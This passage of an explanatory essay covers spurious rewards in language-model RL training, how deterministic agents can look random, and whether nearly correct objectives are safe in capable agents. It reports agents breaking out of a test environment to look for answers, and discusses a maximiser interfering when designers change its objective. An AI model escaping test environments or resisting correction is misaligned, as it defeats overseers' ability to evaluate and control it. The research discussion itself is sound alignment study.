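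**Amplified habits.** Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code, which it couldn't run, for 65% of the problems. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest, which gives its starting score of 49.4% (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0). After training with any of the spurious rewards, it wrote code about 90% of the time or more. Writing code more often can explain only part of the gain in score. If the accuracy of each kind of answer stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would score 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, which is about half of what the coin toss produced.

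In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the amplification to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. With a typical limit of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability to 60% if it starts at 50%, but only to 1.2% if it starts at 1%. Clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already does most, even when the rewards are random.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary update. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because with random rewards the ordinary updates average out to zero, while a small bias in one direction can build up. Their more convincing evidence is a direct test, in which the model often still improved with clipping off and sometimes got worse with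 it on.

Qwen's training data may have included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Results on AIME, a yearly mathematics competition, also suggest contamination. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but none of the weak or spurious rewards added more than 4.5 points on the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data ended.

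Contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found gains on newly generated arithmetic questions that no model could have memorised.

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because they give fewer wrong answers, so the rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. A Llama model that had been trained on a stronger model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, although it may also have been trained on the test questions. Contamination could still explain the Llama model's gain, since both its base model and the model that supplied the answers show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

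The argument also has a mathematical gap, because a stronger model doesn't always lose less learning signal. If n of 16 answers are right, the average loss of signal from random rewards is n(16 − n)/16, which is 3 whether 12 answers are right or only 4. A smaller loss might explain why strong models suffer less, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

To test the idea, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. Both learners had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so that number can't account for the difference between them.

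Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, some runs raised the model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never passed 23%. The training could not have taught the model the answer to any problem, so the model probably learned to use a way of working it already had.

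Luck plays a large part in these results. The 68.5% was the best of 32 runs. In a test on arithmetic, four runs out of eight ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the others gained far less. Across twelve versions of OLMo 2, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Drift at J = 0 would produce roughly this pattern in a model that can easily adopt a useful habit, because random rewards change the model's habits and happen to strengthen the useful one in some runs.

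Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible, because a model may have, before training, a habit of writing code, a memorised solution and a general way of working. J measures only what the rewards could add.

The dispute affects how far other results can be trusted, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. A run with random rewards is a useful control. Rad and colleagues' coding model gained only 0.6 points with random rewards (J = 0), and the Qwen model in the study of reversed questions didn't learn when half the rewards were wrong. The larger gains in those two experiments therefore came from the information in the rewards.

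## How deterministic code comes to look random

The coin-toss rewards in those training runs were random by design, but an agent can look just as erratic when its program contains no randomness. An onlooker might call four kinds of behaviour random, and distinguishing them helps to find the cause.

| Behaviour | Run again from the same start with the same inputs | Run from a slightly different start |
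|---|---|---|
| Random | May differ | May differ |
| Pseudo-random | Identical | Usually unrelated almost at once |
| Chaotic | Identical | Close at first, unrelated later |
| Periodic | Identical, and repeats | Usually ends in the same cycle or a similar one |

A pseudo-random generator computes its numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number called the seed. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 0 it gives 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 and so on, repeating after 16 numbers. Many learning agents use such a generator to explore, and a programmer who has recorded the seed can repeat the run exactly.

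Any deterministic program with finite memory and no new inputs must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats. The cycle may be too long for anyone to notice.

Calling an agent's behaviour "unexplained" describes the observer's knowledge, not the program. Someone who doesn't know the rule, or can't see one of the inputs, may find even an agent that repeats the same cycle of actions unpredictable.

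### A reversed update

Two actions and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show why a reversed update can keep an agent switching.

An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. Arm 1 always pays 1 and arm 2 always pays 2. The agent keeps an estimate Q for each arm, picks the arm with the higher estimate, and picks arm 1 if they are equal. It never explores at random. The correct update after a reward r would be Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q), but the programmer has typed

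Q ← Q − 0.1(r − Q)

Both estimates start at 0.

| Choice number | Estimate for arm 1 | Estimate for arm 2 | Arm chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.21 | −0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | −0.21 | −0.42 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.331 | −0.42 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.464 | −0.42 | 2 |
| 8 | −0.464 | −0.662 | 1 |
| 9 | −0.611 | −0.662 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.772 | −0.662 | 2 |

Each reward is higher than the agent's estimate for that arm, so the reversed update lowers the estimate. Trying an arm therefore makes it look worse, and the other arm soon looks better. Arm 2's estimate falls faster because it starts further below its reward, so the agent sometimes picks arm 1 twice in a row.

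To an onlooker, the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 could easily have come from a coin. One clue that it didn't is that arm 2 is never chosen twice in a row. Ten tosses of a fair coin would contain no consecutive 2s 14% of the time, so ten choices are weak evidence. But the pattern holds for the first 26 choices, which would happen with a fair coin only about once in 200 runs.

The irregularity doesn't last. Each turn increases the distance between an arm's estimate and its true reward by 10%. That distance starts at 1 for arm 1 and 2 for arm 2, so arm 1 needs about seven extra turns for its distance to match arm 2's (1.1⁷ is 1.95). The last extra turn comes on choice 72, and from then on the agent strictly alternates between the arms. Its average reward approaches 1.5, the same as choosing by coin toss.

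The starting estimates matter as much as the sign:

| Update | Both estimates start at | First ten choices | Later choices | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 every time | Always arm 1 | 1 |
| Correct | 5 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | Always arm 2, from choice 65 | 2 |
| Reversed | 0 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | Strict alternation, from choice 72 | 1.5 |
| Reversed | 5 | 1 every time | Always arm 1 | 1 |

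When its estimates start at 0, the correct learner never tries arm 2, a problem that subtracting 3 from both rewards avoided in an earlier example. If they start at 5, every reward is lower than the learner's estimate, so it tries both arms until the estimate for arm 1 drops below 2. The reversed learner that starts at 5 raises its estimate for arm 1 to 5.4, then 5.84, and never tries arm 2.

Two of these runs look erratic at first, and one of them comes from the correct code. When both learners start at 0, the faulty one gets more reward because the bug forces it to try both arms. A developer who compared only average rewards from that start would keep the faulty code.

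On a real computer, the alternation eventually stops. The estimates grow in magnitude by 10% a turn, and after just under 15,000 choices both are too large for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores them as minus infinity. The estimates are now tied, and because ties go to arm 1, the agent plays arm 1 forever.

### Ties and near-ties

When two actions tie for the highest score, the program typically keeps the first one it finds, so the choice depends on the order in which it checks them. That order can change between runs. A database may return the same options in a different order the next time, and the programming language Python by default stores a set of words in an order that can change every time the program starts. An agent that searches through such a set can break the same tie differently from one run to the next, even though its code hasn't changed.

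Rounding can also determine which of two equal options an agent chooses. Suppose a planner compares two routes. The legs of the first take 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 hours, and the legs of the second take the same times in reverse order, so both routes take 0.6 hours. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding the legs in order gives 0.6000000000000001 for the first route and 0.6 for the second, so a planner that picks the shortest time always takes the second. If a programmer reverses the order of the additions, the planner switches to the first.

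Exact ties are common when an objective is flat, meaning it gives many outcomes the same score. In the grid world with a positive step reward, for example, every move was equally good in squares away from the exits.

When two options score almost the same, a small change in an agent's measurements can change which one it chooses. With a crash penalty of 40, the taxi's fast and slow roads both score 5. Suppose the taxi estimates the chance of a crash from recent traffic. At 9.9% the fast road scores 5.05, and at 10.1% it scores 4.95, so small changes in traffic can send the taxi down a different road each day, for no reason a passenger can see.

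These switches barely change the value of the coded objective, but they can still matter if that objective is missing a term. For example, if the fast road passes a school and the designer forgot to score that, the order of a list may determine how many cars pass the school.

A designer can make tie-breaking predictable by adding a second criterion, such as the shorter route, and then a fixed order for any ties that remain. Rounding scores before comparing them removes most tiny differences, such as that between 0.6 and 0.6000000000000001, though two almost equal scores can still round to different values.

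### A learning step that is too large

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. If the step size, or learning rate, is too large, a deterministic learner can become chaotic.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works this out for a learner with one adjustable number, x, and the loss (x² − 1)²/4. The loss is 0 at x = 1 and x = −1, with a hump between them at x = 0. With a step size of a, each update is

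x ← x − a × x(x² − 1)

When the learner is very close to 1, each update multiplies its remaining error by 1 − 2a. At a = 0.5 that factor is 0, so the learner converges on 1 extremely fast. At a = 1 the factor is −1, and the learner jumps from one side of 1 to the other without getting closer. Hofmann gives the boundaries of the behaviours on either side of a = 1.

| Step size | Behaviour |
|---|---|
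| Up to 0.828 | Settles at 1 or −1, and the loss falls at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | Settles at 1 or −1, but the loss can rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two values |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | Cycles through 4 values, then 8, then 16 and so on |
| 1.302 to 1.598 | Mostly chaotic, on one side of 0 |
| 1.598 to 2 | Mostly chaotic, and can cross from one side of 0 to the other |
| Above 2 | Runs away from almost every start |

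At a step size of 1.1, for example, x alternates between about 0.815 and 1.116. The rows for step sizes below 2 assume the learner doesn't start too far out. The chaotic ranges also contain narrow windows of step sizes where the learner falls back into a regular cycle.

At a step size of 2, the update simplifies to x ← 3x − 2x³, which has an exact solution. If x = √2 cos θ, the next value is −√2 cos 3θ, so each update triples the angle and any small error in it. The table shows two learners whose starting points differ by a millionth.

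| Updates | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.500001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.18726 | −1.18731 |
| 8 | 1.169 | 1.165 |
| 10 | 0.878 | 0.927 |
| 12 | −0.354 | 0.209 |
| 13 | −0.974 | 0.609 |
| 14 | −1.074 | 1.376 |

After ten updates the two still roughly agree. After twelve they are on opposite sides of 0, and the position of one no longer helps predict the position of the other. With a step size of 0.5, both would have been within two millionths of 1 after five updates.

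Rounding errors grow in the same way. A programmer might tidy the code by replacing x − 2x(x² − 1) with 3x − 2x³. The two expressions are algebraically equal, but a computer may round them differently in about the sixteenth digit. If that difference triples with each update, it becomes as large as x after roughly 35 updates, so after about 40 the tidied program would probably produce a completely different sequence.

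The long-run averages are much easier to predict than the individual values. From nearly every start between −√2 and √2, the chaotic learner spends half its time more than 1 away from 0, and its average loss is 1/8. That is half the loss at the top of the hump between the two minima, but the learner never settles at either minimum.

Multiplying the loss by 4, a small change to the objective, has exactly the same effect as multiplying the step size by 4. A learner that works well with a step size of 0.5 becomes chaotic after that edit, even though the minima have not moved. The same edit would be harmless to an agent programmed to pick the highest score. Reversing the sign of the loss, by contrast, produces orderly behaviour here. With a step size of 0.5, a learner that starts between −1 and 1 moves smoothly to 0 and stays there, while one that starts further out diverges.

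Oscillation during training isn't always a fault. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and a step that is too large for one direction may suit the others. Hofmann cites experiments in which training drove a network to the edge of stability, where the weights oscillate along the steepest direction, and still made progress.

Real networks are also sensitive to their starting point, mostly at the beginning of training. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small early disturbances reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge towards different minima, and that this effect faded quickly as training continued. An engineer who gets a different network after a trivial edit to the objective therefore can't assume that the edit's meaning caused the difference, because any disturbance of that size, early enough, might have done the same.

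### A ripple one millionth high

A term can be negligible in an objective's score and still take over the behaviour of a learner that follows the slope. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, studied objectives made of a smooth shape plus tiny ripples. One of their examples is

x⁴/4 + ε sin(x/ε), with ε = 0.000001

The ripple changes the score by at most a millionth, but its slope, cos(x/ε), swings between −1 and 1 however small ε is. With a step size of 0.1, the ripple can move x by up to 0.1 in one update. Without the ripple, x would drift smoothly towards 0.

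The learner steps over thousands of ripples at a time and lands at a practically unpredictable point on one of them, so the pushes it gets look like noise. In the long run, Kong and Tao show, the positions it visits are spread approximately in proportion to

exp(−2f/(ησ²))

Here f is the smooth part of the objective, η is the step size and σ² is the variance of the ripple's slope. In the example f is x⁴/4, η is 0.1 and σ² is one half, so the formula becomes exp(−10x⁴). The learner moves over most of the range from about −0.6 to 0.6 and visits the middle most often. Real random pushes of the same size would produce nearly the same spread.

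They estimate that, for this kind of ripple, each update multiplies a tiny gap between nearby runs by about η/(2ε) on average, which is 50,000 here. At that rate, a difference in the sixteenth digit would dominate the result in about four updates.

Very small steps avoid the problem, but the learner then gets stuck in one of the tiny dips between ripples. In a similar example, as the step size grew, x started to alternate between two values inside a dip, and became chaotic at about 3.5ε. With still larger steps, it escaped the dip and explored the whole curve. This erratic behaviour can be useful if the dips come from noise in the data and the designer cares about the smooth part.

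The proof of chaos covers only objectives with one adjustable number, and Kong and Tao also construct exceptions in which the learner ends at a single point. But they saw similar behaviour in a small neural network that predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections. The network kept fluctuating with a step size of 0.02 and settled when the step size was 0.0005. This is only one example, but it shows that the designer doesn't have to put ripples in the objective deliberately.

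### Two learners in a simple game

Each learner so far faced a fixed problem. When two agents learn from each other, every change in one changes the problem for the other, and a small constant in the payoffs can make the result chaotic.

In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer simulated two players learning rock-paper-scissors. A win has a payoff of 1 and a loss −1. Each player has a probability for each move, and that probability grows at a rate equal to the move's current payoff minus the player's average payoff.

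In one starting position, the first player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 1% and scissors 49%, while the second chooses rock 50% and the others 25% each. If ties score zero, paper scores 0.25 on average for the first player, and the whole mixture scores −0.12. Paper's share therefore starts to grow at a rate of 0.37 per unit of time. The second player then adapts to the extra paper, and the first player adapts in turn.

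Sato and colleagues varied only the payoff for a tie, and kept the game zero-sum, so the second player lost whatever the first gained from a tie. With a tie payoff of 0, the players' probabilities cycled in regular patterns. The paper reports measurements for five starting points, and learning was chaotic from three of them at a tie payoff of 0.25 and from four at 0.5. In the most chaotic case, a small difference between two runs doubled about every 11 units of time. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary one will be.

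Sato and colleagues also tried games that were not zero-sum. When a tie gave the first player −0.1 and the second 0.05, the players cycled from rock to paper to scissors and back, spending steadily longer near each move. Reversing the signs of these two payoffs, to 0.1 and −0.05, made the time near each move vary irregularly instead.

In the zero-sum game, each player's long-run average payoff was the same as if both had always chosen the three moves with equal probability, although the payoffs at any given moment varied more. A developer who monitored only the averages would have missed the chaos. With more players, chaos may be normal. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied learning in games with randomly generated payoffs and found that the range of settings in which learning settles down shrinks to nothing as the number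 of players grows.

Chaos can also make outcomes worse. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies a large population that repeatedly splits between two options, such as two roads that slow down as they fill. It proves that when the two roads respond differently to traffic, learners that adapt fast enough become chaotic. The average share of drivers on each road still approaches its ideal value, but the average journey takes longer.

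Drivers can split between two roads in the right proportion on average and still face higher costs. Suppose a share x takes the first road, at a cost of 0.4x each, and the rest take the second, at a cost of 0.6(1 − x) each. The costs are equal when 60% take the first road, and the average cost is then 0.24. In Bielawski and colleagues' model, one particular learning speed makes the share alternate forever between 30% and 90%. The share still averages 60%, but the average cost is 0.33 because many drivers leave the crowded road at the same time and crowd the other one. This cycle is periodic, not chaotic, and some regular cycles in their simulations were less efficient than chaos.

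### Inputs that nobody recorded

A deterministic program can give different answers to what looks like the same question because the person asking can't see all of its inputs, which may include the time of day, a cached file or a silent software update.

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

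All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Once two answers differ by a token, the model is continuing different texts, so the answers can diverge further.

The difference comes from rounding. As with the planner's two routes, the order of the additions affects the result, sometimes greatly. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

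Thinking Machines found that the apparent randomness usually doesn't come from parallel hardware, although many engineers believe it arises because a chip's processors finish in an unpredictable order and the program adds their results as they arrive. The calculations that produce a language model's answer normally don't depend on which processor finishes first, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical results each time.

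The usual cause is the server's load. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Each processor can do a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but some would be idle when it is small, so the software may then divide a sum among several processors and add up the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which comes first.

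The server is deterministic if its input is the full set of requests it is handling, but it looks random to an individual user, who sees only one of those requests. When Thinking Machines used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an early version of this software took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, compared with 26 for the standard software.

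These tiny differences can also disturb training. Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate a model's answers and another to update the weights. If the two round differently, the model is in effect learning from answers by a slightly different model. In one experiment on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for the mismatch. When both programs produced exactly the same numbers, training was stable without a correction. An engineer who saw only the collapse might well have looked for a fault in the reward function.

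### What an observer can infer

Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its objective. If every reward is 0, for example, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including strict alternation and coin tossing.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) faces this problem in working out a reward function from observed behaviour. It first describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then uses further rules to choose among them. One rule favours rewards under which departing from the observed policy would greatly reduce the expected return, which excludes the all-zero reward. Another, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours simple reward functions that are non-zero in only a few situations. These rules are not derived from the behaviour itself, but are reasonable guesses about what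 designers tend to want.

Such a guess could be misleading for the slot-machine agent. Its reward is the payout, and it alternates steadily between arms because of a sign error in the update. But the same behaviour would be optimal for an objective that gave a point for each change of arm, which a designer might well choose to share work equally between two machines.

Randomness sometimes makes an objective easier to infer. If the taxi always takes the slow road, an observer learns only that the slow road scores at least as high as the fast one. A taxi trained with an entropy bonus of weight 1 might take the fast road on 27% of trips, and the observer could calculate that the slow road scores about 1 point more, since ln(73/27) is about 1. This calculation works only if the observer knows that the taxi's randomness comes from an entropy bonus and knows the bonus's weight.

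An observer can learn much more from experiments than from watching. In the most basic experiment, an exact replay, an engineer restores the agent's saved state, including its estimates and any random seed, and feeds it the recorded inputs again. If the choices differ, either the program uses real randomness or the record is missing an input. If they are the same, the recorded state and inputs are enough to explain the behaviour, though the engineer may still not understand it. For a language model, the record must include the batch size unless the software ensures that batch size doesn't affect the output.

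The next experiments change one thing at a time. Reversing the order of the options reveals a tie if the agent's choice changes while the scores stay the same. Sending the same prompt to a busy server and an idle one tests whether load affects the response. Reducing the step size can reveal that a learner is overshooting its target, because the learner may then settle.

Engineers can help identify chaos by making tiny changes of different sizes to the starting state. In the learner with a step size of 2, starting points a millionth apart led to opposite signs after 12 updates. A gap of a billionth would take about six updates longer, because tripling the gap six times multiplies it by 729. If the differences came from an unrecorded random input, their timing would not depend on the size of the change.

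An engineer can test whether an agent responds to its reward by changing the reward. Suppose the slot-machine arms swap payouts, so that arm 1 pays 2 and arm 2 pays 1. If the estimates start at 5, the correct learner ends up on whichever arm pays more, while the reversed one stays on arm 1 either way. If they start at 0, the test fails because the swap doesn't change what either learner ends up doing. The correct learner stays on arm 1 and the reversed one ends up alternating, so neither appears to respond to its reward.

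An engineer who can see the agent's internal numbers can detect the sign error from a single update. The agent received a reward of 1, but its estimate fell from 0 to −0.1.

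## Whether a nearly correct objective is safe in a very capable agent

An engineer who finds a sign error in a slot-machine agent can correct it and run the program again. Some researchers worry about an agent so capable that it could reshape much of the world before anyone corrected it. They argue that in such an agent even a nearly correct objective would lead to disaster. The argument has four steps:

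1. The coded objective leaves out something people value, or gives it the wrong weight.
2. A very capable agent pushes whatever its objective scores to an extreme.
3. To do so, it gives up whatever its objective doesn't score.
4. The result is terrible by the intended standard.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and writer, gave the best-known version of the argument that a nearly correct objective may be unsafe in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He describes a mind that has nearly all human values but no dislike of boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the facts behind them, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, though not that this is true of every value.

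The value-loss bound doesn't rule this out. It limits the harm when every score is nearly right, but leaving out a term that can fall by 1,000 points can make a score wrong by 1,000 points, even if the term takes up one line of code.

Adding a small unwanted term is much safer. If U is a complete and correct objective and an unrelated term W can vary by at most 1 point, an agent that maximises U + W gives up at most 1 point of U. The essay *On the fragility of values* argues along these lines that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out completely, and fragile only during the attempt to define them.

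### What happens to the things nobody scores

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the argument into a theorem. It describes the world by a list of attributes, such as health or free time, and assumes that people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them. The agent's objective includes only some of the attributes.

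If such an agent settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective has fallen to its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that is in the objective, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, and no attribute can go below 0. The coded objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

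| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Coded score | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The intended score rises at first, so early success is weak evidence that an objective is complete. The final score of 14.1 is disappointing but still 71% of the best possible score. A disaster requires at least one omitted attribute that can fall very low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume a condition on the trade-offs, roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When both conditions hold, the agent eventually brings the intended score below any given level, whatever optimisation method it uses.

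The outcome can be much worse under a different resource limit. Suppose two attributes, A and B, count equally, and 2^A + 2^B can be at most 16. The best outcome is 3 points of each, for a total of 6. An agent whose objective contains only A lowers B as far as possible.

| Lowest possible value of B | A at the end | Intended total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| −10 | Just under 4 | −6 |
| −1,000 | Just under 4 | −996 |

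In the last row the agent has given up 1,003 points of B to gain less than one point of A.

The theorem assumes that every attribute competes for resources, which is not always true. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. Something people value might likewise survive as a by-product of something the objective does score, or as a means to it. Yudkowsky's answer, in the case of boredom, was that a maximiser would try new things only while the search was useful, and would then repeat the best thing it had found. By the same reasoning, a recommender might keep some diversity in its content, but only as much as it needed for revenue.

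### Whether learned values would be close enough

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the first step. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but programs that learn faces from photographs almost never leave it out. An agent that learned values from a large amount of data would probably make many slight errors instead, and Yudkowsky's examples reveal little about those.

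Grace adds that people's values differ too, so human values occupy a region rather than a point. If an agent's values fell inside that region, a future it controlled should be no worse for a given person than one controlled by another human.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that cares about everything people care about but trades them off differently. In the paper's example, the agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It never wastes resources, so it ends at a point where one can increase only if the other falls. Cross and colleagues prove that for any such point, some objective that rewards both meals and satisfaction leads the agent there. This includes the point where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

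Their proof allows any trade-off, so it doesn't show what a slight error would do. As a simple example, suppose the squares of meals and satisfaction add up to at most 1, and both matter equally. The table shows how much of the best possible value the agent achieves when the coded objective gives meals too much weight. In one column the true value is meals plus satisfaction. In the other it is meals times satisfaction, and the coded objective applies the weight as an exponent.

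| Weight on meals (correct: 1) | Value is a sum | Value is a product |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 95% | 94% |
| 10 | 77% | 57% |
| Satisfaction left out | 71% | 0% |

In this case Grace is right that slight errors in the weights do almost no harm. Yudkowsky's examples belong in the bottom right corner because he thinks of value as something like a product of its components, so if novelty is zero, the others are worth almost nothing.

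An objective can also be slightly wrong by giving a single state the wrong score. Cross and colleagues also describe an agent that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. It scores three of them exactly as people do, but gives the highest score to the setting that makes two trains collide. A test that tolerates one wrong score in four would pass this agent. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one wrong score among them can be enough to cause a collision. They prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. However strict the test, as long as it tolerates some error, there is an objective that passes it and leads a sufficiently powerful agent to the worst possible state. They construct this objective by adding a very thin spike to the correct one at that state. They concede that it is unnatural, and that their theorems prove only that it exists,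 not that training is likely to produce it.

The spike also shows a weakness in the comparison with faces. A program that generates faces produces typical ones, whereas a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites 2015 research in which image-recognition networks were highly confident about unrecognisable pictures. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about an agent that imitates people than about one that searches for high scores.

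Marklund and colleagues also calculate how much information a safe objective needs. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and prove that

bits needed ≥ D/a

Here *a* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer has to divide by *a* because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to rank a huge number of them sensibly.

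In the simplest case Marklund and colleagues consider, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a safe one at least half the time, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is manageable. But they have far rarer safe outcomes in mind. They suggest that specifying one could take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

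The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. A second version groups similar outcomes but still treats the groups as unrelated. Grace's argument relies on the opposite assumption, that a learner can generalise widely from examples. Choosing between these assumptions requires evidence about how real learners generalise, which the mathematics doesn't provide.

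### Whether the agent has to push so hard

Nobody can build a perfect maximiser, because finding the best action in a complicated world takes too much computation. Grace imagines a household robot made from a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy without looking for strange new ways to make houses tidier. Buyers might well prefer such a machine, since a maximiser with a slightly wrong objective would cause trouble for its owner too. Grace also notes that an agent needs long-term goals to be dangerous in this way. For example, a chess player who cares only about the current timed game has no reason to use that time to raise money for better chess equipment.

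One sign that Grace suggested would support this view was demand mostly for systems such as GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. That sign is now much weaker, because developers train and sell agents that work towards goals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents found a route their designers did not intend when they broke out of a test environment to look for answers. They did more than follow fixed habits, though this doesn't make them maximisers in every situation.

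Designers can also limit optimisation. A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, chooses at random from a top share of the available actions instead of taking the best one. The reward model in the earlier example scored 999 answers correctly but gave its highest score to the one harmful answer. If an agent chooses at random from the top 10% of those answers, its average intended score is 9.3. With the top 1% the average falls to 8.0, and with the top 0.1% the agent always gives the harmful answer, worth −10.

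Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, optimising even an objective that contains very little information about people's wishes can do better than uninformed behaviour, if a strong enough KL penalty keeps the agent close to a harmless starting point. The theorem shows that a suitable strength exists but not what it is, and a very strong penalty prevents the agent from achieving much of what it otherwise could.

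### Correcting the objective in use

The recommender did well until midway, so its designers could have changed the objective then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent can reach the best possible state if designers regularly change its objective, even if the objective never includes every attribute. At each stage, the designers score the two attributes where extra resources would do the most and the least good, and the agent holds everything else fixed.

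In the example, the designers might begin with revenue at 1 and diversity at 7. The agent brings both to 5, because that gives the highest sum for the same total of squares. The designers then switch the objective to engagement and well-being, and the agent brings those to 5 as well, which puts the intended score at its maximum of 20.

This works only if people can tell which attributes matter most at each stage, and if the agent can avoid disturbing the rest. The agent also has to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere when they change its objective. Cross and colleagues fear that a maximiser would interfere, because a new objective would usually lead to a lower score on the old one. The agent would probably not correct itself either. Yudkowsky points out that a paperclip maximiser judges every action, including a change to its own objective, by how many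 paperclips it expects to result.

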